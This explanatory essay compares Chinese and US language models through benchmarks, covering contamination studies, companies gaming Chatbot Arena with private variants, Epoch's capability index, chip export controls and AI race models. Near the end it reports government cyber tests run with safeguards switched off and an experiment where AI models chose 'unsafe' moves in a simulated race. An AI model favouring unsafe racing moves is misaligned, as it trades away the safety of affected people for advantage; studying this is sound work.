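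ChinAI's *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models* reported that GPT-4 Turbo led both Ernie 4.0 and Baichuan's best model by more than four points in the April 2024 results of SuperCLUE, a widely cited Chinese benchmark. SuperCLUE's questions are in Chinese, which should have favoured the Chinese models. The results don't directly test Baidu's October claim, because Baidu had compared Ernie 4.0 with an older version of GPT-4. But only six months after its release, Ernie 4.0 was already clearly behind GPT-4 Turbo.

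SenseTime's model was absent from that list because, the company said, SuperCLUE had stopped taking submissions before the release. SenseChat V5 later scored 80.03 on SuperCLUE, compared with 79.13 for a January version of GPT-4 Turbo. SenseTime publicised this as proof that it had overtaken OpenAI. However, the test had about 2,200 questions, so chance could easily account for a lead of 0.9 points, and OpenAI had already released a newer GPT-4 Turbo. SenseChat was also far behind in programming, but the result can fairly be described as parity with GPT-4 Turbo on other tasks in Chinese.

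### Questions the models had already seen

Contamination can also raise a model's score. After Google gave Gemini Ultra only a hundred extra training steps on website extracts that matched the training set of HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the model's score rose to 96.0%. Google left that result out of its main table and reported 87.8% for the model without the extra training, well below GPT-4's 95.3%.

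The effect was larger on a weaker model. *Skywork* (2023), the technical report on a Chinese 13-billion-parameter model, describes an experiment on an early version that had been trained on 500 billion tokens. Its developers added one billion tokens of text resembling the benchmarks, which increased the training data by only 0.2%. The model's GSM8K score rose from 6.9% to 40.7%, and its score on a set of Chinese exam questions rose from 28.3% to 50.8%. It also became worse at predicting ordinary English and Chinese text.

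Skywork's developers then looked for signs of such training in other companies' open models. GSM8K has practice problems, which developers may train on, and test problems, which they should not. The researchers had GPT-4 write a third set in the same style and measured each model's loss, or prediction error, on all three. A model that has seen none of the sets should have about the same loss on each.

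| Model | Developer | Loss on practice problems | Loss on test problems | Loss on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Meta | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.33 |
| Skywork-13B | Skywork | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan | 0.72 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| Qwen-14B | Alibaba | 0.42 | 1.03 | 1.14 |
| Aquila2-34B | Beijing Academy of AI | 0.39 | 0.78 | 1.29 |

Alibaba's Qwen predicted the practice problems far better than the test problems, so it had very probably trained on them or on something similar. The rules allow this, and OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on part of the practice set. But it is misleading to compare such a model with one that has not trained on practice problems. The result for Aquila2 is more serious, because it also predicted the test problems much better than the new ones. Most likely, test problems had got into its training data.

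Skywork's developers had an interest in making rivals look bad, but a later study using a different method supports their findings on the practice problems. *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024) measured how often models reproduced the next five tokens of a problem exactly. Qwen-14B did so 48% of the time on GSM8K's practice text and 24% on comparable reference text. On the test problems, the difference was small, at 26% against 22%.

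Neither method shows how many points a model gained. Scale AI, an American company that supplies training data to AI developers, measured this directly by paying people to write a new test. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes the test, called GSM1k. The team started with 2,108 problems and kept 1,205 after discarding those that failed checks or had answers of the wrong size. They did not publish GSM1k, so that nobody could train on it.

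The comparison is valid only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. Zhang and colleagues showed people four GSM8K problems and one new problem and asked which was the odd one out. People chose correctly 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Other people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new set may have been slightly easier.

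The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's did worse at almost every size, and 01.AI's Yi and Google's Gemma did so to a lesser extent. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude showed little or no drop, and several Claude models did slightly better. The models most likely to reproduce GSM8K problems tended to lose more points, which suggests they had memorised some of those problems.

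Models that had memorised old problems could still solve new ones. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved over half of them, as many as a Llama 2 model 25 times its size. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no drop, and Zhang and colleagues doubted that Mistral had cleaned the data for just one model. They thought it more likely that a strong enough model can solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones. On this evidence, contamination explains some of the surprising scores of small models in both countries, but not GPT-4's lead over them.

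Every lead over GPT-4 that developers claimed on MMLU was smaller than 5 points, so contamination, the presence of test questions in training data, could decide the contest. OpenAI estimated from 1,000 sampled questions that only about 0.6% of MMLU had appeared in GPT-4's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) flagged 13.8% of 513 MMLU questions as contaminated and estimated that this raised scores by 3 to 5 points, depending on the category. In a smaller test, six models' scores fell by an average of 7 points when the researchers reworded questions to refer to things indirectly. Rewording can make a question harder as well as unfamiliar, so not all of that drop is due to contamination.

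### Blind votes and their critics

Chatbot Arena, the Berkeley group's site for comparing unnamed models, has no fixed questions. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how visitors write their own prompts, vote for one model, a tie or "both are bad", and learn the models' names only after voting. This prevents developers from training on the questions in advance and voters from favouring a famous name.

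The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank players in sports:

*probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))*

A model that is 100 points ahead should win about 64% of the votes that are not ties, and one that is 10 points ahead about 51%. By March 2024 the site had collected more than 240,000 votes. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a paper by the team that runs the site, found that the votes agreed well with experts' ratings. In late March, Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 in the ranking for the first time, about three weeks after Anthropic claimed to be ahead. The votes measure what visitors like rather than what is correct, but they are independent of Anthropic's benchmarks, so the result was good support for its claim.

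As a high ranking on Chatbot Arena became valuable, developers looked for ways to improve theirs. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on the site under false names and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March. Academic laboratories tested none. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, a Canadian developer whose own models were ranked on the site, and they disclosed this.

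Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good, because each score is partly luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice without telling the site's operators. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

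Arena, as the site is now called, replied that the difference was ordinary noise because the identical copies' margins of error overlapped. That is true but does not answer the objection, because a company that can pick its best score benefits from noise. With margins of about 21 points either way, the highest score among 27 identical copies would on average be about 22 points too high.

Arena had a stronger argument about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated the advantage with an assumed spread between versions and got inconsistent results, about 100 points for 10 versions but about 50 points for 20. Arena calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, assuming that the versions do not really differ, and this gain would shrink as new votes came in. If the versions do differ, a company can also find the one that the site's visitors like best.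 Arena considers this a benefit because it helps companies identify their best models. But the model that visitors prefer in short conversations may not be the best at other work, and Meta's Llama 4 entry was not the version that the company released to the public.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena's prompts, while 83 open-weight models together got less than a third. When they trained a model on more of this data, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that this benchmark has 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result does not show how the model would do with human voters. It also said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test models under it.

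Singh and colleagues collected their data on private tests in early 2025 but suspected the practice was older. In November 2024, Google took first place on the 14th, OpenAI on the 20th and Google again on the 21st, each time with a new version. A week is too short to develop a new model, so Google probably had several ready. For 2024, it is therefore safer to treat models a few points apart as tied.

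Willison criticised the site's first reply for not addressing companies picking their best score. A month after the paper came out, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) partly addressed this problem. If a company has tested more than ten versions in parallel, the site marks the released model's score as provisional until the model receives 2,000 new votes. LMArena also promised to list the models it had retired and to publish all the votes behind the ranking. It did not adopt two of the paper's main proposals, a fixed limit on private versions and publication of every score.

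## The measured gap between US and Chinese models, and the effect of chip controls

A Chinese developer that claimed in spring 2024 to have matched GPT-4 would have been about a year behind OpenAI even if the claim were true. Researchers therefore often measure the gap in months. They take the best Chinese model's score and look up when a US model first scored as high. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time Chinese developers will need to match today's best US model, which can only be forecast.

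No single benchmark works for the whole period, because the newest models get nearly everything right on the older ones. Epoch AI combines many of them in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index assumes that each model has one level of capability and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and it fits all of these numbers to the known scores at once:

*expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))*

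A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A benchmark's slope describes how sharply scores rise around that point. Because models and benchmarks are on one scale, Epoch AI can compare two models that nobody has run on the same tests. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

Epoch AI measured how far Chinese models trailed US models on each day from 2023 to December 2025. It took the best Chinese model's score on its index and counted the time since the leading US model last scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. Every model that led the index in that period was American.

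### The gap in 2023 and 2024

The table reads the gap off the same scores at four Chinese releases, so it can differ slightly from Epoch AI's day-by-day figures.

| Released | Chinese model | ECI | First US model at about that level | ECI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Yi-34B | 117.3 | GPT-3.5 (Nov 2022) | 116.6 | 11 months |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | 125.5 | GPT-4 (Mar 2023) | 125.8 | 14 months |
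| Sep 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | 129.3 | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 128.5 | 4 months |
| Dec 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 136.5 | o1-mini (Sep 2024) | 136.4 | 3.5 months |

On this measure, no Chinese model reached GPT-4's level before DeepSeek-V2, so Baidu's October 2023 claim to have matched GPT-4 was at least half a year early. The gap then shrank from more than a year to about four months within 2024, partly because US models had improved little in the year after GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, scored less than a point higher than GPT-4.

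The exact number of months is uncertain. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for GPT-4 runs from 118.6 to 130.4 points, which is about as wide as the gap between GPT-4 and o1-mini. Its score for DeepSeek-V3 also covers an improved version from March 2025, so it is probably too high for the original. The gap also grows each day until a better Chinese model comes out, so measuring it on release day gives the smallest gap. OpenAI had released the full version of o1, which scored 142.3, three weeks before DeepSeek-V3 came out.

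iFlytek's chairman, Liu Qingfeng, forecast that GPT-5 would widen the gap again, possibly to more than a year, Dong reported. In Epoch AI's later list, the first Chinese models to come within a point of GPT-5's score on the index were Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and Zhipu's GLM-5.1, which appeared around the beginning of April 2026. That was eight months after GPT-5, so Liu was too pessimistic.

### Closed, or eight months wide

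In April 2026 Stanford University's annual AI Index Report described the gap as largely closed, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). According to an AI-generated digest on Caixin's page, DeepSeek's R1 trailed OpenAI's o1 by 0.4% in February 2025 on a ranking based on users' votes, and Claude Opus 4.6, with a score of 1,503, led ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 by 2.7% in March 2026.

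A percentage lead makes little sense on this kind of scale because the zero point is arbitrary. If the site added 1,000 points to every model's score, the lead would fall from 2.7% to 1.6% even though the models had not changed. The difference in points is more useful because it can be converted into an expected share of votes. A lead of 2.7% is about 40 points, so by the Arena formula voters would prefer Claude in about 56% of the votes that were not ties. The lead in February 2025 was about 6 points, or 51% of such votes. By Stanford's numbers, the gap was small in March 2026 but larger than a year earlier.

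The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reached a very different result two weeks later. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it considered the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It fitted a statistical model much like Epoch AI's, but estimated the difficulty of each task instead of each benchmark. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which put it eight months behind.

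CAISI also looked at the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report. On those, V4 Pro was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The choice of benchmarks therefore changed the model's estimated lag by six months. The table shows how uneven V4 Pro's results were.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
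| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (private) | rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek's V4 Pro was close to the best on widely used public tests and far behind on the two whose tasks were not public. Contamination, or training aimed at well-known benchmarks, would likely produce this pattern. It could also mean that the model was weaker at long practical tasks, since it struggled with the hacking challenges too. CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China, but it settled on its benchmarks before seeing any results and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly.

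CAISI and Stanford disagree mostly because they measured different things. Visitors to a voting site mostly ask for things that all good models can do, so two models can be nearly tied there even if one solves far more hard problems. By CAISI's estimate, GPT-5.5 had about 12 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. CAISI's measure better shows what a model can do at its limit, but the votes are probably more relevant to an ordinary user choosing a chatbot.

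The gap on Epoch AI's index falls between these estimates. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, a level US developers had first passed five months earlier with Gemini 3 Pro. The index relies heavily on public benchmarks, so it may understate the gap for the same reason that DeepSeek's report did.

### Kimi K3 and after

US officials and companies had been taking comfort in estimates that US models were six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's ranking for front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps). *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that K3 came third, behind the same two models, on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a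 testing firm.

The headline was premature. scaling01 calculated that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Intelligence Index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score. Agent tasks and short programming problems, which K3 did well on, make up 58% of the Intelligence Index. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, K3 trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

The gap was widest in hacking. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and US government institutes had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best US models reached step 28.5. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's software, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so for about 20. The institutes switched off the US models' safeguards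 for these tests, so the results compare the models' abilities rather than what a customer would get.

Comparisons of released models also leave out models that developers have but haven't released. Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview from February 2026, six weeks before its limited launch in April. scaling01 extended the Chinese trend line and expected a Chinese model to match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after that launch. This forward-looking gap is about twice the backward-looking one.

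A few weeks later the gap looked smaller again. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model five ECI points behind the best closed one on 1 September. Epoch AI had measured an average gap of eight points, or four months, since January. These figures compare open models with closed ones, but they are a fair stand-in for China and the United States because nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights and the best US models do not.

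In October Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro entered the Intelligence Index in fourth place, with 55 points. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, noted that it had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the index. By early December the top closed models were 11 to 12 points ahead of it, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag at 93 days on 3 December. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated a longer lag of six to seven months for hacking, based on Zhipu's GLM-5.3.

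At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models are roughly three to seven months behind the best public US models, depending on the task. The gap was similar at the end of 2024, but three months may now represent a larger difference in capability because the leading models have been improving faster.

### What the chip controls barred

Chinese developers had to close this gap with worse access to AI chips. On 7 October 2022 the US Department of Commerce began to require a licence, which it would normally refuse, for exporting the most powerful of these chips to China. The rule covered only chips that were fast and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. These included Nvidia's A100 and the new H100.

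Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800 for China, which computed as fast as the barred chips but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, at 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia could legally sell them for about a year. On 17 October 2023 the department dropped the test of link speed and judged chips by their processing power, including power relative to the chip's area, which barred the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much less processing power.

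| Chip | Processing speed (trillion 16-bit operations per second) | Link speed (GB per second) | Memory speed (TB per second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 600 | 2.0 | barred in October 2022 |
| A800 | 312 | 400 | 2.0 | barred in October 2023 |
| H100 | 989 | 900 | 3.35 | barred in October 2022 |
| H800 | 989 | 400 | 3.35 | barred in October 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 900 | 4.0 | from 2024; licence required from April 2025 |

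The H20 has only 15% of the H100's processing speed, which is a serious handicap for training. But its memory is faster, and memory speed is usually the bottleneck when a model answers users. The 2023 rules therefore restricted training new models more than running finished ones.

### How Chinese developers trained anyway

Many Chinese developers had bought chips ahead of the US export controls. DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, had about 10,000 A100s before the first rule took effect. Tencent told investors in November 2023 that its stock of chips would last for at least a couple more generations of its Hunyuan model. Other developers rented access to chips, since the rules governed the export of chips but not their use over the internet. A Chinese company could therefore train on Nvidia processors in a data centre abroad.

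iFlytek could do less of this, because the US government had put it on a trade blacklist in 2019. It trained Spark 4.0 entirely on a computing platform built with Huawei, Dong reported, and presented the model as a sign of Chinese self-sufficiency. Spark 4.0 does show that a company could train a competitive model on Chinese chips by mid-2024. It says little about the cost, since iFlytek did not disclose how many chips it needed or for how long.

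DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips. The slow links between these chips were a particular problem for a mixture-of-experts model, because its experts are spread over many processors and every token must travel to the ones the router picks. DeepSeek's technical report describes several remedies. The router sent each token to experts on at most four machines. The engineers dedicated 20 of each chip's 132 computing units to moving data, and they arranged the work so that one batch of tokens was in transit while the chip computed another. They also did most multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which the H800 can process twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

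### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million processor-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Those hours amount to about eight weeks on 2,048 processors.

The sum covers only the final training run. Taboga notes that it leaves out earlier research and the trial runs in which DeepSeek tested its design. It also excludes salaries, data and the price of buying the chips. Taboga adds that DeepSeek's costs were mostly self-reported and that analysts later doubted them. He compares them with estimates of $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B and $192 million for Gemini Ultra.

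Those comparisons exaggerate DeepSeek's advantage because the estimates use different hourly prices. Meta reported 30.84 million processor-hours for Llama 3.1 405B. At DeepSeek's price of $2 an hour, those hours would have cost $62 million, 11 times as much as V3 rather than 30. Epoch AI's figures for the two models' training compute differ by the same factor. DeepSeek therefore got about as much computation out of an hour on an H800 as Meta did out of an hour on an H100. It saved money mainly because its mixture-of-experts model needed less computation.

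The October 2022 rule therefore did little to stop this kind of training. DeepSeek's engineers had to work around the slower links, and they largely succeeded, with help from 8-bit arithmetic.

### Held back, or pushed toward efficiency

The argument that the controls held Chinese developers back rests mainly on training compute. Alibaba used about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Qwen2.5-72B in 2024, a fifth of what Meta used for its largest Llama. A year later, Epoch AI estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Alibaba's trillion-parameter Qwen3-Max and 3.8 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, 25 times as much. The Qwen3-Max estimate is speculative, but it would have to be very wrong for the gap not to have grown. If the controls work, the gap should grow after the stricter rule of 2023, as stockpiled chips age.

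Chinese developers named chips as the constraint. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. Two years later, Moonshot temporarily had to stop taking new subscribers to K3 because it could not serve them all, according to Taboga. K3 also generated text at less than half the speed of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

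Funding is the obvious alternative explanation for the gap. According to the digest on Caixin Global's page, US private investment in AI in 2025 was 23 times China's. With that much more money, US companies would have trained larger models even without chip controls. This weakens the general argument that compute explains the gap, though it doesn't explain what Liang said about his own company.

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found evidence for the other reading in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They counted how often developers copied language-model projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, around major US policy decisions. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for Chinese projects and by 0.012 for US ones, and the difference was largest around the export controls. After October 2022, Chinese researchers also shifted toward subjects such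 as compressing models and running them efficiently.

Jin and colleagues describe this as an association, and the evidence supports no more than that. The comparison with the United States accounts for things that affected both countries, such as the excitement over ChatGPT, which was released less than two months after the first rule, but not for things that affected only China. The most important of these is that OpenAI and Anthropic did not serve Chinese customers, which gave Chinese developers a good reason to use open models whatever chips they had. Copying a project is also different from releasing a model with open weights.

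Developers that faced no chip restrictions also released open weights and made their models more efficient. Meta released open weights before any large Chinese company did. Mistral released an open mixture-of-experts model in December 2023, five months before DeepSeek-V2. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4's score with about a twentieth of the compute, but methods had improved everywhere since OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored five points higher than DeepSeek-V2 with slightly less compute, although earlier Phi models had shown signs of contamination. DeepSeek was unusually good at efficiency in late 2024, but it is much less clear that the chip controls were the reason.

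The readings are compatible, since a shortage of chips can make engineers use them more efficiently and still leave them with a worse model than they would otherwise have built. The controls probably limited how much Chinese companies could train and serve from 2024 on, and somewhat increased an interest in efficiency that small budgets had already created. They probably explain very little of the gap in 2023, when Chinese companies could still legally buy H800s and had only just started building chatbots.

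A change in chip supply would provide better evidence. If a Chinese developer suddenly gets more chips and trains a much larger model, then it had been limiting its use of computing power by necessity rather than choice. Kimi K3, which has three times as many active parameters as K2, hints at this, but Moonshot has not said what hardware it used for training. Records of chips ordered, delivered and rented would show whether developers lacked chips or money. Within China, researchers could compare companies that lost access to chips in 2019, such as iFlytek, with similar companies that kept buying them until 2023. They could also check whether European start-ups with the same budgets became efficient as quickly.

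Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, may also help explain the small gap, independently of chips. US officials have accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If much of the catching up relies on distillation, Chinese developers could stay a few months behind with far less compute but would struggle to get ahead. Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation contributed, and it can't be inferred from the number of months between the models.

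## Whether competition makes developers less careful: models and experiments

When rivals are only a few months behind, a developer that holds back a finished model for testing may lose its lead. Researchers can't tell from launches alone whether this risk makes developers less careful, because they can't observe how the same company would have behaved without rivals. They have therefore built mathematical models of such races and, more recently, paid people to play them as games.

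### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of a race to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world, rather than a race to release chatbots. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner's safety level is s, the AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the other teams took.

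A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.6, enmity is 0.5, and both teams know all this. If A takes full precautions, B can overtake it by lowering its own safety level to just under 0.8. B's expected payoff would then be almost 0.8, compared with 0.5 if it let A win, so it cuts its precautions. A has to cut its own in response, and this continues until A's safety level reaches 0.4. To overtake A now, B would have to go below 0.2, which would give it no higher an expected payoff than letting A win (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). B therefore stops competing, and A builds its AI with a 60% chance of disaster.

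In general, when the teams know each other's capabilities:

*winner's safety level = lead in capability ÷ enmity*, up to a maximum of 1

If enmity rises from 0.5 to 1 in this example, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If enmity stays at 0.5 but A's lead grows from 0.2 to 0.5, A can take full precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues then drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a limit, μ. When μ is high, capability matters much more than the speed a team gains by skipping precautions. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

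| Teams | Enmity | μ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

More enmity between teams makes a disaster more likely in every case. Adding teams usually does too, partly because the leader's average advantage shrinks, from a third of μ with two teams to a sixth of μ with five. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

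Knowledge affects risk less consistently than the paper's abstract suggests. Risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. But when teams that know their own capability also learn their rivals', the risk can double, as in the last row, or fall, as in the first.

This result depends largely on the model's assumption that one team wins everything in a single race. ChatGPT's success did not stop Google, Anthropic or DeepSeek from selling chatbots later, and a company that expects another chance next year has less reason to take risks now. The model also assumes that precautions only slow a team down, although testing can improve a product, and it includes no customers, courts or regulators.

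It is more realistic about what developers can gain by skipping precautions. OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after training it, and the average gap between Chinese and US models is also seven months. When testing takes about as long as a lead lasts, skipping it can determine which developer comes first.

### When safe development survives

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that teams calculate their best move perfectly. The Anh Han of Teesside University and several colleagues have instead used evolutionary models, in which developers imitate whoever is doing well. If strategy A earns f_A and strategy B earns f_B, a developer using B switches to A with this probability:

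*1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_A − f_B)))*

The higher β is, the more reliably the better strategy spreads. Developers also occasionally switch at random.

The results depend on the rules of the race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) later tested one version with human players. In this version, two companies move at the same time in each round. A safe move advances a company by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. An unsafe move also earns more points immediately. Against a safe rival it earns 2.4, compared with 1 for a safe move, and against an unsafe rival it earns 2, compared with 0.6. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it averages nine.

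The company that is ahead at the end receives 100 points, or 50 if the two are tied. It then risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned:

*risk of setback = maximum risk × share of unsafe moves*

The maximum risk is 10%, 60% or 90%. A company that loses the race keeps its small earnings and faces no setback.

In a nine-round race, two companies that always move safely earn 59 points each. Two that always move unsafely can expect 61 points each if the maximum risk of a setback is 10%, 27 if it is 60% and 7 if it is 90%. But if one company moves safely whatever its rival does, the rival can win by half a step with just one unsafe move. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that move carries only a 10% risk of a setback, and the rival can expect 99 points.

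The evolutionary model includes two strategies that copy the rival's previous move, one starting safe and the other starting unsafe. When better strategies spread reliably, companies that are always unsafe do best if the maximum risk is 10%. Copiers that start unsafe do best at 60%, and copiers that start safe do best at 90%. In this model, safe development survives only if the risk is high and careful companies respond to a rival's unsafe move with one of their own.

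*To Regulate or Not* (2020), in which Han and colleagues modelled an earlier version of the race, found that safety rules help only when unsafe development benefits each developer but leaves everyone worse off. The newer game illustrates this. At the 60% maximum, a ban on unsafe moves would raise the earnings of two unsafe companies from 27 to 59 points. At 10% it would lower their earnings by 2 points each, and at 90% it would change little, because the model already predicts mostly safe play. The 2020 paper also found that, under some conditions in long races, a regulator should encourage risk-taking. In 2022, Han and colleagues proposed letting developers choose whether to make a binding promise to act safely and having regulators punish those who broke it.

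The earnings in this example belong to the companies alone. If an accident also harms the public, a ban may be worthwhile at the 10% maximum too.

### What the human players did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each player took the role of a company and saw the rival's moves after every round. The 100-point prize was worth £2.

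The researchers' main preregistered predictions were that players would make more safe moves at the 90% maximum than at 60%, and that players' attitude to risk, measured by a choice of six gambles, would predict their moves. The data supported neither. The table compares the players' moves from the second round on with the evolutionary model's predictions, as Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reconstructed them in *Humans Are More Diverse*.

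| Maximum risk | Unsafe moves predicted | Unsafe moves by players |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 56.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing how the first two groups had behaved. Its higher rate of unsafe moves is only just statistically significant and could reflect other differences between the groups. The groups played months apart, and 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

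The predictions in the table assume a β of 2, which makes the better strategy almost certain to spread. To fit the players' behaviour, the researchers had to lower β to 0.01, so that a strategy earning 50 points more than another attracts an imitator only 62% of the time. With that much noise, the fit only weakly supports the model.

After their predictions failed, the researchers ran the exploratory analysis that produced the findings the paper is named for. In a simple statistical model, a player's odds of moving unsafely were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just moved unsafely. In a more detailed model, this ratio was 1.9 for players whose own last move had been safe. When the researchers allowed each pair its own baseline level of unsafe play, the ratio fell to 1.3 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come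 from differences between pairs.

The evidence about falling behind is even weaker. When both players had just moved safely, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, but this was barely statistically significant, and only in one version of the analysis. In the simplest version, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to move unsafely, though that could be chance. Being behind may well have tempted people to take risks, but these results are too weak to say that it "drives" risk-taking.

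Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition made players less careful than they would have been alone. A version in which some players had no rival would test this directly. The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, whereas an unsafe AI system can hurt people who had no say in its release.

Fernández Domingos and Han recommend more transparency and monitoring, so that a company does not feel it has to match a rival's unsafe behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues warn about too much information, but the two papers concern different facts. Knowing that a rival is close to catching up can encourage a company to cut corners, while knowing that the rival is still testing its model may discourage this.

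### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven AI models play the same race, each against a copy of itself, and compared them with the human players. In the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. It was 56% for people and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models.

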